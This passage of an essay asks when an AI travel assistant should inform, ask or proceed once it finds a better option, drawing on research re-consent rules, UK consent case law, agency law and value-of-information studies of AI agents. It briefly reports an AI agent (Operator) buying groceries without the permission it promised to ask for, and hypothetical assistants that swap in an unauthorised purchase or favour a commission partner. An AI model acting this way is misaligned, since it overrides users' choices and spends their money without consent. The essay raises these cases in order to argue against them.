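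SACHRP also accepts that a participant may show she still consents by continuing to attend study visits after hearing the news. But attending a visit is an action, so this doesn't mean that silence shows consent. If the assistant messages Ana about the train and she doesn't answer, she may not have looked at her phone. A reply that says "window seat, please" would be much better evidence that she still wants to fly.

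### The burden of being asked again

People who run trials commonly object that frequent re-consent wears participants out. SACHRP wants IRBs to choose the least burdensome method that circumstances allow, and its example of a burdensome one is making participants review and initial every page of a revised form whenever something minor changes. The University of Kentucky adds that overusing re-consent may lead participants to take consent less seriously, which would weaken the protection it is supposed to provide.

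The worry is plausible, but neither document offers evidence for it, and SACHRP acknowledges that little is known about how re-consent works in practice. It also applies mainly to long forms. Someone who gets a whole consent document again has to find the one paragraph that changed, whereas a short sheet takes less time and makes the change obvious. Southlake's *Guidelines for Providing New Information* (2026), from a Canadian hospital's ethics board, requires a short update form for people already enrolled. Where researchers do use a revised full form, ICH wants them to mark the new information clearly. In these cases the lighter method also informs people better, so respecting participants' time does not conflict with respecting their choice.

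The conflict is real when not asking participants also means not telling them. SACHRP says that in some low-risk cases researchers needn't check whether participants still want to take part, and probably needn't tell them the news either. One of its examples is a study that raises its upper age limit from 60 to 70, and it seems right that nobody has to be told about that. But the general principle is doubtful, because a participant might appreciate hearing about something even if it wouldn't make her leave.

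### Montgomery and the right to choose between risks

The research rules deal with people who have already agreed. For patients who are still deciding, the leading UK case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), whose facts the UK Supreme Court retold in *McCulloch*. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and small, her baby was larger than usual, and she had raised concerns about a vaginal delivery. Diabetic women have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will not fit through the pelvis. Her doctor didn't mention this risk because she thought Montgomery would then ask for a caesarean, and the doctor believed caesareans were not in women's interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

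The Supreme Court awarded her damages. The doctor couldn't defend herself by showing that other responsible doctors would have kept quiet too. The judges reasoned that it takes medical skill to know what the risks are, but that the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, and her reasons may have nothing to do with medicine. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to make patients aware of any reasonable alternative treatments and of any material risks in the treatment they recommend. A risk is material if either of these is true:

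- A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to.

The clause about the particular patient protects people with unusual concerns, such as the volunteer who dreads needles. It also makes the doctor's reason for keeping quiet count against her. She expected the information to change Montgomery's decision, which was strong evidence that it was material. The researchers in Brooklyn had made the same mistake when they avoided the word "cancer".

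Montgomery sued for negligence, so the judges had to decide whether her doctor had taken reasonable care and whether any failure to do so had caused the injury, not whether her consent was void. A negligence claim can fail even when the patient never heard about a serious risk, as happened in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018). Mrs Duce had a hysterectomy that left her with permanent nerve pain. She lost because gynaecologists in 2008 didn't understand that risk well enough to have a duty to warn her, and because she would have had the operation anyway. Dougherty's account of void consent has much the same two limits.

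### Who decides what counts as a reasonable alternative

*Montgomery* left open how to tell whether an alternative is reasonable. Eight years later, the UK Supreme Court had to decide that question in a case about the death of Neil McCulloch.

McCulloch, who was 39, went into hospital in March 2012 with severe chest pains. Tests were compatible with pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He improved and went home, but was back two days later. Catherine Labinjoh, a cardiologist, looked at a new scan of his heart and went to see him. He told her he had no chest pain. She didn't suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he wasn't in pain and the diagnosis was still unclear. He went home again on 6 April and died the next day, after fluid in the sac compressed his heart.

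McCulloch's family argued that Labinjoh should have told him that anti-inflammatories were an option. The medical experts disagreed about whether they were a good one. One considered it usual to prescribe them even to patients without pain, because reducing the inflammation would reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain, and pointed to McCulloch's history of stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable.

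That finding decided the case, because the Supreme Court held that a doctor may use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. (In rare cases, a court can reject the supporting opinion because it doesn't withstand logical analysis.) Labinjoh had that support, so she had no duty to mention the drugs, and the family lost.

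The judges gave a numerical illustration of the test:

1. A patient's condition has ten possible treatments, and a responsible body of medical opinion regards each of them as possible.
2. The doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports her.
3. She must tell the patient about the one she recommends and the other three, with the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each. If having no treatment is also reasonable, she must mention that too.
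4. She doesn't have to mention the remaining six.

So a doctor can't describe only her favourite treatment, or shorten the list of four by guessing what interests the patient. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had raised the possibility of telling an uninterested patient about fewer alternatives. The judges rejected this because it would create uncertainty, although they accepted that a patient can ask for more or less information.

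However, the doctor can leave out a treatment even if she knows that other responsible doctors consider it reasonable. One doctor could therefore offer a patient four treatments and another could offer the same patient ten, and neither would be negligent.

### Does the professional test narrow the choice too much?

Robert Weir, the barrister for McCulloch's family, argued that this undermines the right to choose that *Montgomery* had recognised. The doctor has the information and the patient doesn't, so the patient may never hear about an option the doctor leaves out. He then can't ask for it or look for another doctor who would provide it. Weir also argued that deciding what is "clinically suitable" involves a value judgement. A doctor might think, for example, that a small chance of avoiding heart trouble isn't worth a bad stomach, and the patient might disagree. Weir wanted the courts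 to decide which alternatives are reasonable, partly by considering which ones a patient would find significant.

The UK Supreme Court replied that, under *Montgomery*, doctors still decide questions of medical skill, including which treatments suit a patient. It also gave several practical reasons, some stronger than others.

One concern is that patients would get too much information. The BMA warned against "bombarding" them with every possible treatment for every possible diagnosis, since too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. This is a good reason to filter the options, but it doesn't show that the doctor's opinion should be the filter, because Weir's test would also have filtered them, by what patients care about.

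The judges also thought that doctors would face a conflict if they had to describe treatments they considered unreasonable. Their example, taken from an earlier case, was a common treatment that is dangerous for a particular patient because of another condition he has. But Weir denied that his test would force doctors to offer clinically unsuitable treatments. Doctors can evidently mention a treatment and advise against it in the same conversation, as Labinjoh did when she talked to McCulloch about draining the fluid around his heart. He already knew this was possible, but she didn't consider it a reasonable option.

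Hindsight is a more serious problem. A doctor has to know during the appointment what she must say, and she can't foresee what a court will make of competing experts years later. The barrister for the General Medical Council said that courts would be looking through a "retrospectoscope". The judges were worried that doctors would protect themselves by listing every option, however inappropriate. The judgment cites no evidence for this prediction, and Weir pointed out that *Montgomery* already makes doctors predict what a court will say about risks. Still, it is easier to predict which risks matter for one treatment than for ten.

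These arguments make a reasonable case against a duty to describe all ten. They are much weaker when the doctor knows of a single alternative that other responsible doctors would offer. One more sentence would hardly bombard the patient with information, and the doctor would know about the disagreement at the time. The judges considered and rejected an exception for such cases because they thought it would make the law harder to apply and bring back the conflict in the doctor's role.

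### One new drug under both tests

Suppose Ben has severe migraines and has joined a year-long US trial of a monthly injection. In the fourth month, the FDA approves a daily tablet for migraine. This matches an example on SACHRP's list, so the researchers should normally tell him. How they do it depends on what the tablet offers:

- If the approval covers only a rare type of migraine that Ben doesn't have, the change is minor for him and a conversation is enough.
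- If the tablet works about as well as the older treatments, some participants might prefer it. The change is significant, and Ben signs an information sheet.
- If the tablet works far better than anything else available, the change is major. Ben goes through the full consent form if the trial is still recruiting, and signs an information sheet if it isn't.

Under CIOMS, the researchers would renew Ben's consent if the tablet could affect his willingness to continue. They have to tell him about the tablet even if they are convinced that the injection is better.

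Now suppose Ben is an ordinary patient in the UK. Both drugs are available, and his doctor recommends the injection. What she must tell him depends on her view of the tablet:

- If she considers it a reasonable alternative but prefers the injection, she must tell him about it.
- If she considers it unreasonable because nobody knows its long-term effects, and a responsible body of doctors agrees, she can leave it out. She can do so even if she knows that other responsible doctors prescribe it.
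- If she considers it unreasonable but no responsible body of opinion supports her, leaving it out is negligent.
- If she has never heard of it, she is negligent only if doctors in her position should have known about it.

So Ben could hear about the tablet as a trial participant and never hear about it as a patient, even if he dreads needles. It can also go the other way. Suppose he hates taking pills every day and would never choose the tablet. A doctor who considers it reasonable must still mention it, unless he asks her not to, while news that couldn't affect his willingness doesn't trigger the research rule. Neither test is simply stricter than the other:

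| | Ben might change his mind | Ben wouldn't change his mind |
|---|---|---|
| The professional considers the tablet reasonable | Both tests require telling him | Only the professional test does |
| The professional considers it unreasonable | Only the willingness test does | Neither does |

The contrast is a little less sharp in practice, because the research rules also rely on expert judgement. A herbal cure that his neighbour believes in might affect Ben's willingness to stay in the trial, but it isn't a significant finding. SACHRP's example is a drug that the FDA has approved, so experts have already checked it.

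There is a fairly good reason to hold researchers to a test that doesn't depend on their opinion of the alternative, because they need participants to stay, and participants take risks partly for the benefit of future patients. Doctors don't usually have the same interest in keeping a patient on one treatment. Timing may matter as well. *McCulloch* was about which options a doctor should put to a patient, and didn't deal with a treatment that appears after the patient has agreed to another. The General Medical Council's guidance on reviewing decisions just before treatment covers that situation, and its standard is close to the willingness test.

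### If the adviser is an AI system

Under the willingness test, Ana's assistant would have to ask whether hearing about the train might affect her willingness to go ahead with the flight. It can answer without a precise probability by sorting the news into SACHRP's three categories. If the train scores 90 against the flight's 80, the news is at least significant. If the train scores 70, the news may be minor, though the assistant's scores leave out things like waking up rested.

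The assistant would have no IRB, however. In a trial, the researcher proposes how to inform participants and the board makes the final decision. An assistant that decides whether its own discovery matters is doing both jobs. If it earns a commission from airlines, it also has an interest in Ana continuing, just as a researcher has an interest in keeping volunteers. Its developer could partly make up for the missing board by deciding in advance which changes users must always hear about, such as a much lower price or a much earlier arrival.

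The professional test is harder to transfer because it needs a responsible body of opinion. Doctors can supply one if an AI system gives medical advice. For travel advice, the nearest equivalent might be the opinion of experienced travel agents. Agreement among other AI systems would be weaker support than it looks, because systems with similar training could all fail to mention the train for the same bad reason.

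Professional opinion also covers only part of Ana's decision. The assistant can use expertise to establish that the train has a free berth and arrives before her meeting, but whether sleeping there is a *reasonable* way to travel depends mostly on Ana. If the assistant ruled the train out because most business travellers dislike sleeping on trains, it would be making the kind of choice that *Montgomery* reserved for the patient.

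The worries about overload and defensive practice apply to AI systems too. An assistant may find hundreds of routes, so it needs a filter even more than a doctor with ten treatments does. But it can show Ana a short list and keep the rest available in case she asks, which takes it almost no effort but would take up much of a doctor's appointment. A company that fears complaints might instead have its assistant report every route it finds and make Ana confirm her choice each time. That would protect the company, but Ana would probably soon start pressing "yes" without reading.

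The assistant could avoid both problems by using expertise only to rule out options that can't do what Ana needs, then applying the willingness test to the rest. It would rule out a train that arrives after her meeting but keep the night train. Because Ana might well prefer the night train to the flight, the assistant should tell her about it before paying for anything nonrefundable.

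## When a better option ends an agent's authority and when a contract still binds

Estate agents, brokers and employees who buy supplies act on instructions that may be weeks old. US agency law has therefore had to settle when an instruction stops applying even though nobody has withdrawn it, a question the medical rules mostly leave open.

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation.

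### Reading an old instruction today

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wishes it to act that way. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, the agent may do what the principal's words designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives, as it reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". If the agent knows what she meant, it must follow that meaning. Otherwise it must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of.

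Ana typed "a flight rather than the coach" before the train was an option, so the assistant has to work out what her instruction means now that there is a train.

This doesn't let it buy the train ticket. In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may also buy petrol, because the delivery requires it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document in an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant can probably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, because the boss named a goal and left the means open. But Ana named the means, so a train ticket would replace her instruction rather than help to carry it out.

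Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) why an agent should go by what the principal would want today. In DeMott's account, an agent is an extension of the principal, while a trustee is more like a substitute who decides what would be best for someone else. The principal keeps control throughout and can send new instructions at any time, and whatever the agent does directly changes her legal position. It would be odd if an agent under her control today could rely on last week's instructions to do something she would reject today.

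On DeMott's account, the assistant also can't simply do what is best for Ana, because it has to follow her present wishes, which may differ from her interests.

There is a difficulty, though. Ana's present wish, taken literally, is still to fly, because she hasn't heard about the train.

### When authority ends without a word from the principal

A principal can revoke an agent's authority whenever she likes, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Even if she says nothing, the authority ends under sections 3.06 and 3.09 when the agent should realise from the circumstances that she "no longer would assent" to its acting for her.

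Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of an agent instructed to buy silver. If the price doubles overnight, the agent may reasonably infer that its authority has ended or is at least suspended.

The example helps with the difficulty about present wishes. Suppose the client slept through the price rise. If the agent woke him and asked only whether he still wanted silver, he would say yes. The agent's authority would still be in doubt, so it must depend on what the client would say if he knew the new price. Likewise, the assistant should consider what Ana would say if she knew about the train.

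An agent's authority ends only when the agent should conclude, not just suspect, that the principal would object. This is a higher threshold than the one in clinical trials, where researchers have to tell a volunteer about news that might affect her willingness to continue. The test also depends on what the agent could notice, so if the assistant had no way of finding out about the train, it could still rely on the instruction.

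Silver at twice the price is a worse purchase than the client had in mind. But the flight is usually still as good as it was when a night train becomes available, and the client has another option that may be better. When a better offer turns up, courts have often focused more on whether the agent reported it than on whether the agent's authority had ended.

### The duty to pass on better offers

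Section 8.11 sets out the duty to inform, and O'Hare (2019), in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, quotes it in full. An agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that it knows, has reason to know or should know, if either of these is true:

- The agent is aware, or has grounds to think, that the principal would want to hear them.
- The facts are material to the agent's duties to her.

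The principal can tell the agent that she doesn't want to hear such things, and the agent needn't share them if that would break a superior duty to someone else, for example by revealing another client's secrets. O'Hare points out that the duty to inform is separate from the duty of loyalty, so an agent can breach it by staying silent even without a selfish motive.

In an Arkansas case on the state judiciary's website, an owner authorised a broker to sell a property for $15,000. The broker sold it for $17,600, but reported a price of $15,000 and claimed the other $2,600 for himself. The court held that the broker should have told the owner about the better sale at once and couldn't keep the excess. The owner's permission to accept $15,000 didn't entitle him to conceal a higher price.

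Unlike that broker, the agent in an English case from 1927 was honest, which makes the case more useful here. According to isurv's summary of *Keppel v Wheeler*, the agent had found a buyer "subject to contract", meaning the owner had agreed to sell but could still back out. A better offer then came in. The agent thought he had finished his work for the owner, so he passed the offer to the buyer instead of to the owner. The Court of Appeal let him have his commission but made him pay the owner the difference between the two prices. The owner was in much the same position as Ana, who has made her choice but hasn't yet bought anything.

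A better price doesn't prove that the principal would change her mind. In a 1985 decision that Hall Approved reproduces, an Arizona appeals court listed reasons someone might knowingly sell for less than the best price, including tax, a need for cash and a wish to get the sale over with. Ana may have similar reasons for flying.

### Three versions of the train

Suppose the train costs €10 less than the flight and takes all night. Nothing suggests that Ana would object to flying, so the assistant keeps its authority. She might like to know about the train, but the assistant can mention it when it confirms the booking.

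In another version, the train costs half as much as the flight and arrives an hour earlier, and the plane ticket is nonrefundable. This case is harder because Ana might hate sleeping on trains, so the assistant can't be sure she would give up the flight. But section 3.09 is about her assent to what the assistant is about to do, which is to spend her money irrevocably before she has heard about a much better train. Most people wouldn't assent to that, even many who would end up flying. The most natural conclusion is that the assistant's authority is suspended until she answers. If the ticket were refundable, the assistant could buy it and tell her about the train, since she would probably be glad to have a seat in reserve.

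This reading goes a little further than the Arkansas and English cases, where the agents lost because they hadn't passed on the offer. On either view, the assistant should wait before buying the nonrefundable ticket, because buying it first and mentioning the train afterwards would breach the duty to inform. The difference matters mainly if the assistant buys the ticket anyway. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to bear the cost himself, while one who only kept quiet owes compensation for any loss his silence caused the principal.

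In the last version, the railway has put on an emergency train because fog will probably close the airport. The assistant's authority to buy the flight ends, even if Ana would never take a night train, because what she asked for has become much worse, as in the silver case. The assistant doesn't gain authority to book the coach instead, since she told it not to.

| What the assistant finds | Authority to buy the flight | Duty to report |
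|---|---|---|
| A train that costs €10 less | Continues | Can wait until the booking is made |
| A train at half the price that arrives earlier | Suspended if the ticket is nonrefundable | Before paying |
| An emergency train, because the flight will probably fail | Ends | At once |

### Once there is a contract

Now suppose the assistant finds the much better train an hour after buying the plane ticket. Ana would no longer assent to the purchase, but she has a contract with the airline, and a better offer elsewhere doesn't normally release anyone from a contract.

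DeMott writes that a principal's consent "continues to lurk" after she has given it, and can bind her to a transaction she would by then prefer to avoid. This is consistent with the rule about present wishes, because that rule governs what the assistant may do for Ana. Her obligations to the airline depend on what the airline could reasonably believe.

Ana can even owe the airline for a ticket that the assistant had no authority to buy. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts as long as the other side can reasonably believe, based on something the principal did, that the agent still acts for her. If Ana had linked the assistant to her airline account and then cancelled her instruction without telling the airline, a purchase by the assistant could still bind her. She would have to take the matter up with the assistant's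 provider.

The contract still binds because the other party relies on it. Once the airline has sold Ana a seat, it stops offering that seat to other people. Desai and Riedl argue that if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, nobody could safely deal with an agent, so having one would be of little use. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, focuses on the principal instead and argues that people who choose to act through agents shouldn't escape the consequences of that choice.

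The assistant has no comparable stake in Ana's instruction. If she changes her mind before it pays, it has wasted a little searching. That helps explain why section 3.10 lets a principal revoke an agent's authority even if she had agreed not to. One exception is a "power given as security", which protects someone else's interest. For example, a borrower may give a lender the power to sell her car if she stops repaying the loan. She can't normally take that power back, because the lender relied on it when lending the money.

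An airline that sold Ana a seat an hour ago has hardly relied on the sale, and may well lose almost nothing from a single cancellation. But the contract protects Ana too, since the airline can't take back her seat just because another passenger has offered double. Neither side could plan much if the other could back out whenever the losses so soon after the sale were small.

A contract also doesn't end an agent's duty to inform. Neely describes a Canadian case in which a property agent learned of a second, better offer and didn't tell the seller, who later found out that the first buyer had resold at a profit. The judge held that the agent should have told the seller immediately, and that this duty continued until the sale closed, because the seller might still have had options. So the assistant should tell Ana about the much better train even after buying the flight, since she may be able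 to change the ticket for a fee.

### Leaving room for a better offer

People who know that a better offer may turn up can plan for it. Company mergers are the most developed example. A board signs an agreement to sell its company, but the shareholders usually vote weeks or months later, and another bidder may offer more in the meantime. Many agreements therefore contain a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets the board leave the deal for a superior offer. If the board does so, the first buyer often receives a fee to compensate it for relying on the agreement.

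*Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003) concerned an agreement without such a clause. NCS was insolvent and had agreed to merge with Genesis and to hold a shareholder vote even if its own board stopped recommending the merger. According to Willkie's law firm memorandum *Delaware Supreme Court Strikes Down Absolute Lock-Up of Merger* (2003), shareholders with over 65% of the votes had committed to voting yes, so the result was certain before the vote. Omnicare then offered $3.50 a share, more than twice the value of the Genesis deal, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds “Absolute Lock-ups” Invalid* (2003).

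A lower court had found the arrangement reasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. The majority held that without an effective fiduciary out, these terms were "preclusive and coercive" and therefore unenforceable (opinion on FindLaw). In *Out with Fiduciary Out?*, Firer and Libson (2023) read the decision as requiring a public company's merger agreement to let the board withdraw if a superior offer arrives before the shareholders approve the deal.

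Genesis had relied on its agreement, just as the airline relies on Ana's. But a board acts for its shareholders, and Genesis knew they hadn't voted yet. The airline has no reason to think a customer who has paid is still waiting for someone's approval.

The strongest objection to *Omnicare* is that a buyer who can't get certainty may walk away, leaving the shareholders with no deal. The two dissenting judges thought the holding should apply only to the facts of the case, and later Delaware judges have tended to read it narrowly. In 2008, Vice Chancellor Lamb refused to block the sale of WCI Steel, which the majority shareholders had approved in writing on the same day as the board, and remarked that *Omnicare* was "of questionable continued vitality" (Milbank, 2008). Paul, Weiss reports a similar ruling in a case about the company OPENLANE. The judge declined to assume that every merger without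 a fiduciary out should be stopped, especially when no better offer had appeared, because the shareholders might lose the existing deal.

In both cases, the companies avoided the problem by shortening the gap between signing and approval to about a day, which leaves little time for a better offer to arrive. Ana can do the same by confirming the flight at the moment of payment. Or she can buy a refundable fare, which is her version of a fiduciary out. Refundable fares usually cost more, so a nonrefundable fare can be a sensible choice, provided that Ana makes it herself.

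### Whether agency law suits AI agents

Ana's assistant isn't a legal agent, and people disagree about whether the law should treat it like one. Desai and Riedl quote the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who wants people to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense". They also cite Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who expect the law to eventually recognise increasingly independent software as a legal person.

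Desai and Riedl think that agency law should guide AI agents only by analogy. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and in their view software can't consent to anything. The law also controls human agents through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which don't deter a program. They also worry that companies would call their software a legal agent to avoid responsibility. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

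These are good reasons not to sue the assistant, but they don't count against using the rules as a standard for how it should behave. Whether Ana would still assent to buying the flight depends on Ana, so the assistant can try to work it out without having consented to anything or being afraid of a judge. The company behind it can be liable if the assistant gets the answer wrong. Desai and Riedl themselves propose something close to this, treating agency law as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid.

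A more awkward problem is whose agent the assistant would be. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models put instructions from the platform and the developer before the user's. Desai and Riedl argue that, under agency law, an assistant built that way could be working for the company that deployed it. They imagine an assistant told to buy a record player for under $450. It follows that instruction but pays $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300, because the assistant's maker has a deal with the more expensive shop.

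For this reason they want developers to add loyalty to the usual aims of making AI systems helpful, harmless and honest. A vague line about "partners" in the terms of service would be a poor substitute. Under section 8.06, a principal's consent excuses a disloyal act only if the agent has disclosed the material facts and the consent covers that specific act, or a type of act she could reasonably expect. DeMott notes that ordinary agreements can be much vaguer and still be valid. So Ana's "book a flight" could authorize the agent to buy a ticket and still not excuse a hidden commission on it.

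Companies can avoid some of this legal uncertainty. O'Hare found that Delaware law leaves it unclear whether even human company officers have a general duty to inform their boards, and recommended that companies write the duty into their bylaws. An AI company could promise its users that the assistant will report better options before it commits their money. Ana could then rely on that promise without anyone having to decide whether software can be an agent.

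The assistant would still have to keep the promise. Desai and Riedl expect software to be less able than people to disobey a duty to inform, but one of their examples should make developers cautious. OpenAI said that Operator, an AI agent it released in January 2025, would ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. A *Washington Post* reporter found that it had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking him. Asking before every action would have prevented that, but it would frustrate users who want the work done for them, so Desai and Riedl call for research into when an AI agent should ask.

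## Choosing between asking, telling and going ahead

Suppose the flight is running normally, the assistant still has authority to buy it, and Ana would probably turn the night train down but might not. Whether the assistant should ask her first depends partly on whether the chance that she would switch, multiplied by what she would gain by switching, is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that Ana would switch, and switching would leave her £40 better off. Asking is then worth 0.3 × £40 = £12. If she values the time and attention the interruption takes at £2, the assistant should ask. For these amounts, it should ask whenever the chance that she would switch is above 2/40, or 5%.

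Waiting for her reply can cost much more than the interruption. Suppose the fare is £60 below the next cheapest and has a one-in-four chance of selling out before she answers. That risk adds 0.25 × £60 = £15 to the cost of asking now, bringing it to £17, so the assistant should just buy the flight.

The £17 is a slight overestimate, because losing the cheap fare doesn't hurt Ana if she takes the train. The probability that she would still want the flight is 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.7 × £15 = £10.50, which brings the cost of asking down to £12.50. That is still 50p more than the benefit, but asking would be worth it if the chance of her switching were 0.31 instead of 0.3. Nobody can estimate Ana's preferences that precisely, so the calculation is useful only when the cost and benefit are clearly different.

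The assistant could also buy the flight and tell her about the train straight afterwards. If cancelling costs £10, she gains £30 by switching instead of £40, so telling her is worth 0.3 × £30 - £2 = £7. Here is how the choices compare, using the simpler £17 figure:

| Situation | Ask first | Buy, then tell | Buy, say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fare, £10 to cancel | £10 | £7 | £0 |
| Fare may rise, £10 to cancel | -£5 | £7 | £0 |
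| Fare may rise, no refund | -£5 | -£2 | £0 |

In the last row, telling Ana scores -£2 because she spends time reading about a train she can no longer take. The calculation therefore favours silence, but it leaves out the agent's duty to inform her and the chance that she will want the train next time.

A better choice for that row is to ask, wait only ten minutes, and buy the flight Ana asked for if she doesn't reply. Suppose she has an even chance of replying in that time, and the fare has a one-in-fifty chance of selling out. Asking is now worth half of £12, or £6, and costs £2 + £60/50 = £3.20. So a risk of losing the fare is often a reason to wait less rather than not to ask.

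### Where the numbers come from

Decision theorists call the £12 the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a rule for AI agents. The agent works out three quantities for each question it could ask:

1. The expected value of its best choice after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers.
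2. The expected value of its best choice now.
3. The cost of the question.

It subtracts the second and third from the first and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking. For Ana, with the flight's value set at £0, the result is £12 - £0 - £2 = £10.

In one of their tests, an agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across this and three other kinds of task, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the new flights varied only in the same eight features as the earlier ones, such as price and number of stops. Ana's earlier trips may be of very little help in predicting how she feels about sleeping on a train.

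Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the 0.3, just as it didn't determine the train's score. Suppose that before finding the train, the assistant gave a 0.9 chance that Ana preferred the flight and a 0.1 chance that she preferred the coach. It can keep that 9 to 1 ratio by assigning 0.63 to the flight, 0.07 to the coach and 0.3 to the train, or by assigning them 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9.

So the assistant has to get the number from somewhere else, such as Ana's past choices, what similar travellers do, or its own guess. Dong and colleagues' method prompts the language model for its probabilities, which worked in their tests. But Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found that their own version of the rule didn't reduce the burden on users. They tested it with eight models on customer-service tasks, using simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked.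 In a follow-up with three models, they compared it with a plain limit on the number of questions. Under the same limit, the value-of-information rule picked questions that a separate AI judge scored 8.8 points lower out of 100, and the agents completed the tasks less well for the same burden.

The £2 burden of a question is easier to study. Zhang and colleagues give each question one point, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable, because the user had already answered it or the agent could have looked it up. They then showed two annotators pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators found the conversation with the higher score more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Avoidable questions accounted for most of this effect. The length of the questions hardly mattered, which suggests that people mind pointless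 questions more than long ones. Asking Ana which city her meeting is in, when the answer is in her calendar, would therefore score higher than asking whether she would like a night train, which only she can say.

Limiting agents to one to three questions per task reduced this burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of their reward. The reward figure slightly overstates how well the limits worked, because the agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. The limits kept 49–80% of the extra reward that came from asking. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The users were simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a real traveller would resent a message, and the burden also depends on whether she is at lunch or giving a talk. According to *Security and Privacy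 in Agentic AI*, where to set the threshold for asking "remains an open question".

### Confidence and permission

A serious objection to deciding this way is that if the assistant asks only when it is unsure, a confident assistant never has to ask, and its confidence replaces Ana's consent.

The objection is right about the rule as Dong and colleagues wrote it, because their agent may act on whichever option scores best. Suppose Ana is £40 better off with whichever of the flight and the train she prefers, and the assistant is 95% sure that she prefers the train:

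- Buying the train ticket without asking is worth 0.95 × £40 - 0.05 × £40 = £36 more than buying the flight.
- Asking first is worth 0.95 × £40 - £2 = £36 more than buying the flight.

The two options are equal. Above 95%, the rule favours buying the train ticket without saying anything. Sun's surgeon likewise went ahead with the nose without saying anything.

The remedy is to count only what Ana has authorised as something the assistant can do now. She authorised a flight, so the comparison is between buying the flight and asking. At 95%, asking wins by £36, and the surer the assistant becomes that she would prefer the train, the more it has to gain by asking. Used this way, the calculation governs only whether to pause an act that she has already authorised. It never licenses a substitute, however high the number gets. (A delegated goal such as "get me there cheaply" would put the train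 among the authorised acts.)

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds the same restriction into its framework for agents that offer help unprompted. The agent keeps a ledger of what the user has permitted, separate from its beliefs about her. It may believe that she would be willing, but that belief "cannot substitute for actual permission". Only a verified event, such as her giving or withdrawing consent, changes the ledger. The agent then weighs acting, asking and staying silent, but only among acts the ledger allows. The paper is a survey and doesn't test the framework, but separating beliefs from permissions answers the objection in principle.

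*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that even if an agent has exactly the same goals as the principal, the principal should prefer to delegate every possible decision to it only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she comes to expect the same. Ana may trust a confident assistant that far about punctuality, but she has little reason to do so about whether she would enjoy the train.

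The assistant can still skip the question when it is confident that Ana would refuse the train. If it is 98% sure, asking is worth only 0.02 × £40 = 80p, so it buys the flight without asking. That is much less troubling, because she asked for a flight. But if the assistant is wrong about her, it will stay wrong, since she never hears about the trains she would have liked. Telling her afterwards, even occasionally, gives her a chance to correct it.

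The calculation also applies only if her consent to the flight still stands. If it has lapsed, the assistant can't buy the ticket without asking her, even if asking costs £17.

### Looking before acting

None of this helps if the assistant never notices the alternative. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for agents that includes looking as well as asking, and tests how well agents meet it.

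In their example, a user wants an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent's search displays a single booking but reports a total of two. The request takes for granted that only one reservation fits, and if the agent cancels the one it can see, it may cancel another Sophia Silva's flight. Under the standard, an agent may act only if every claim that the act relies on meets one of these conditions:

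- *Settled.* The claim is true in every situation that could have produced what the agent has observed. For example, a search that lists every match returns only one.
- *Answered.* The agent put the doubt to the user, who resolved it in favour of the act or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- *Disclosed.* The agent told the user about the doubt while the act could still be undone.

So the agent can open the second reservation, ask the user which one she means, or cancel one and tell her while she can still get it back. Unlike the calculation, the standard applies "whatever the chance of a collision", so an agent that thinks there is a 1% chance of cancelling the wrong flight still has to look or ask.

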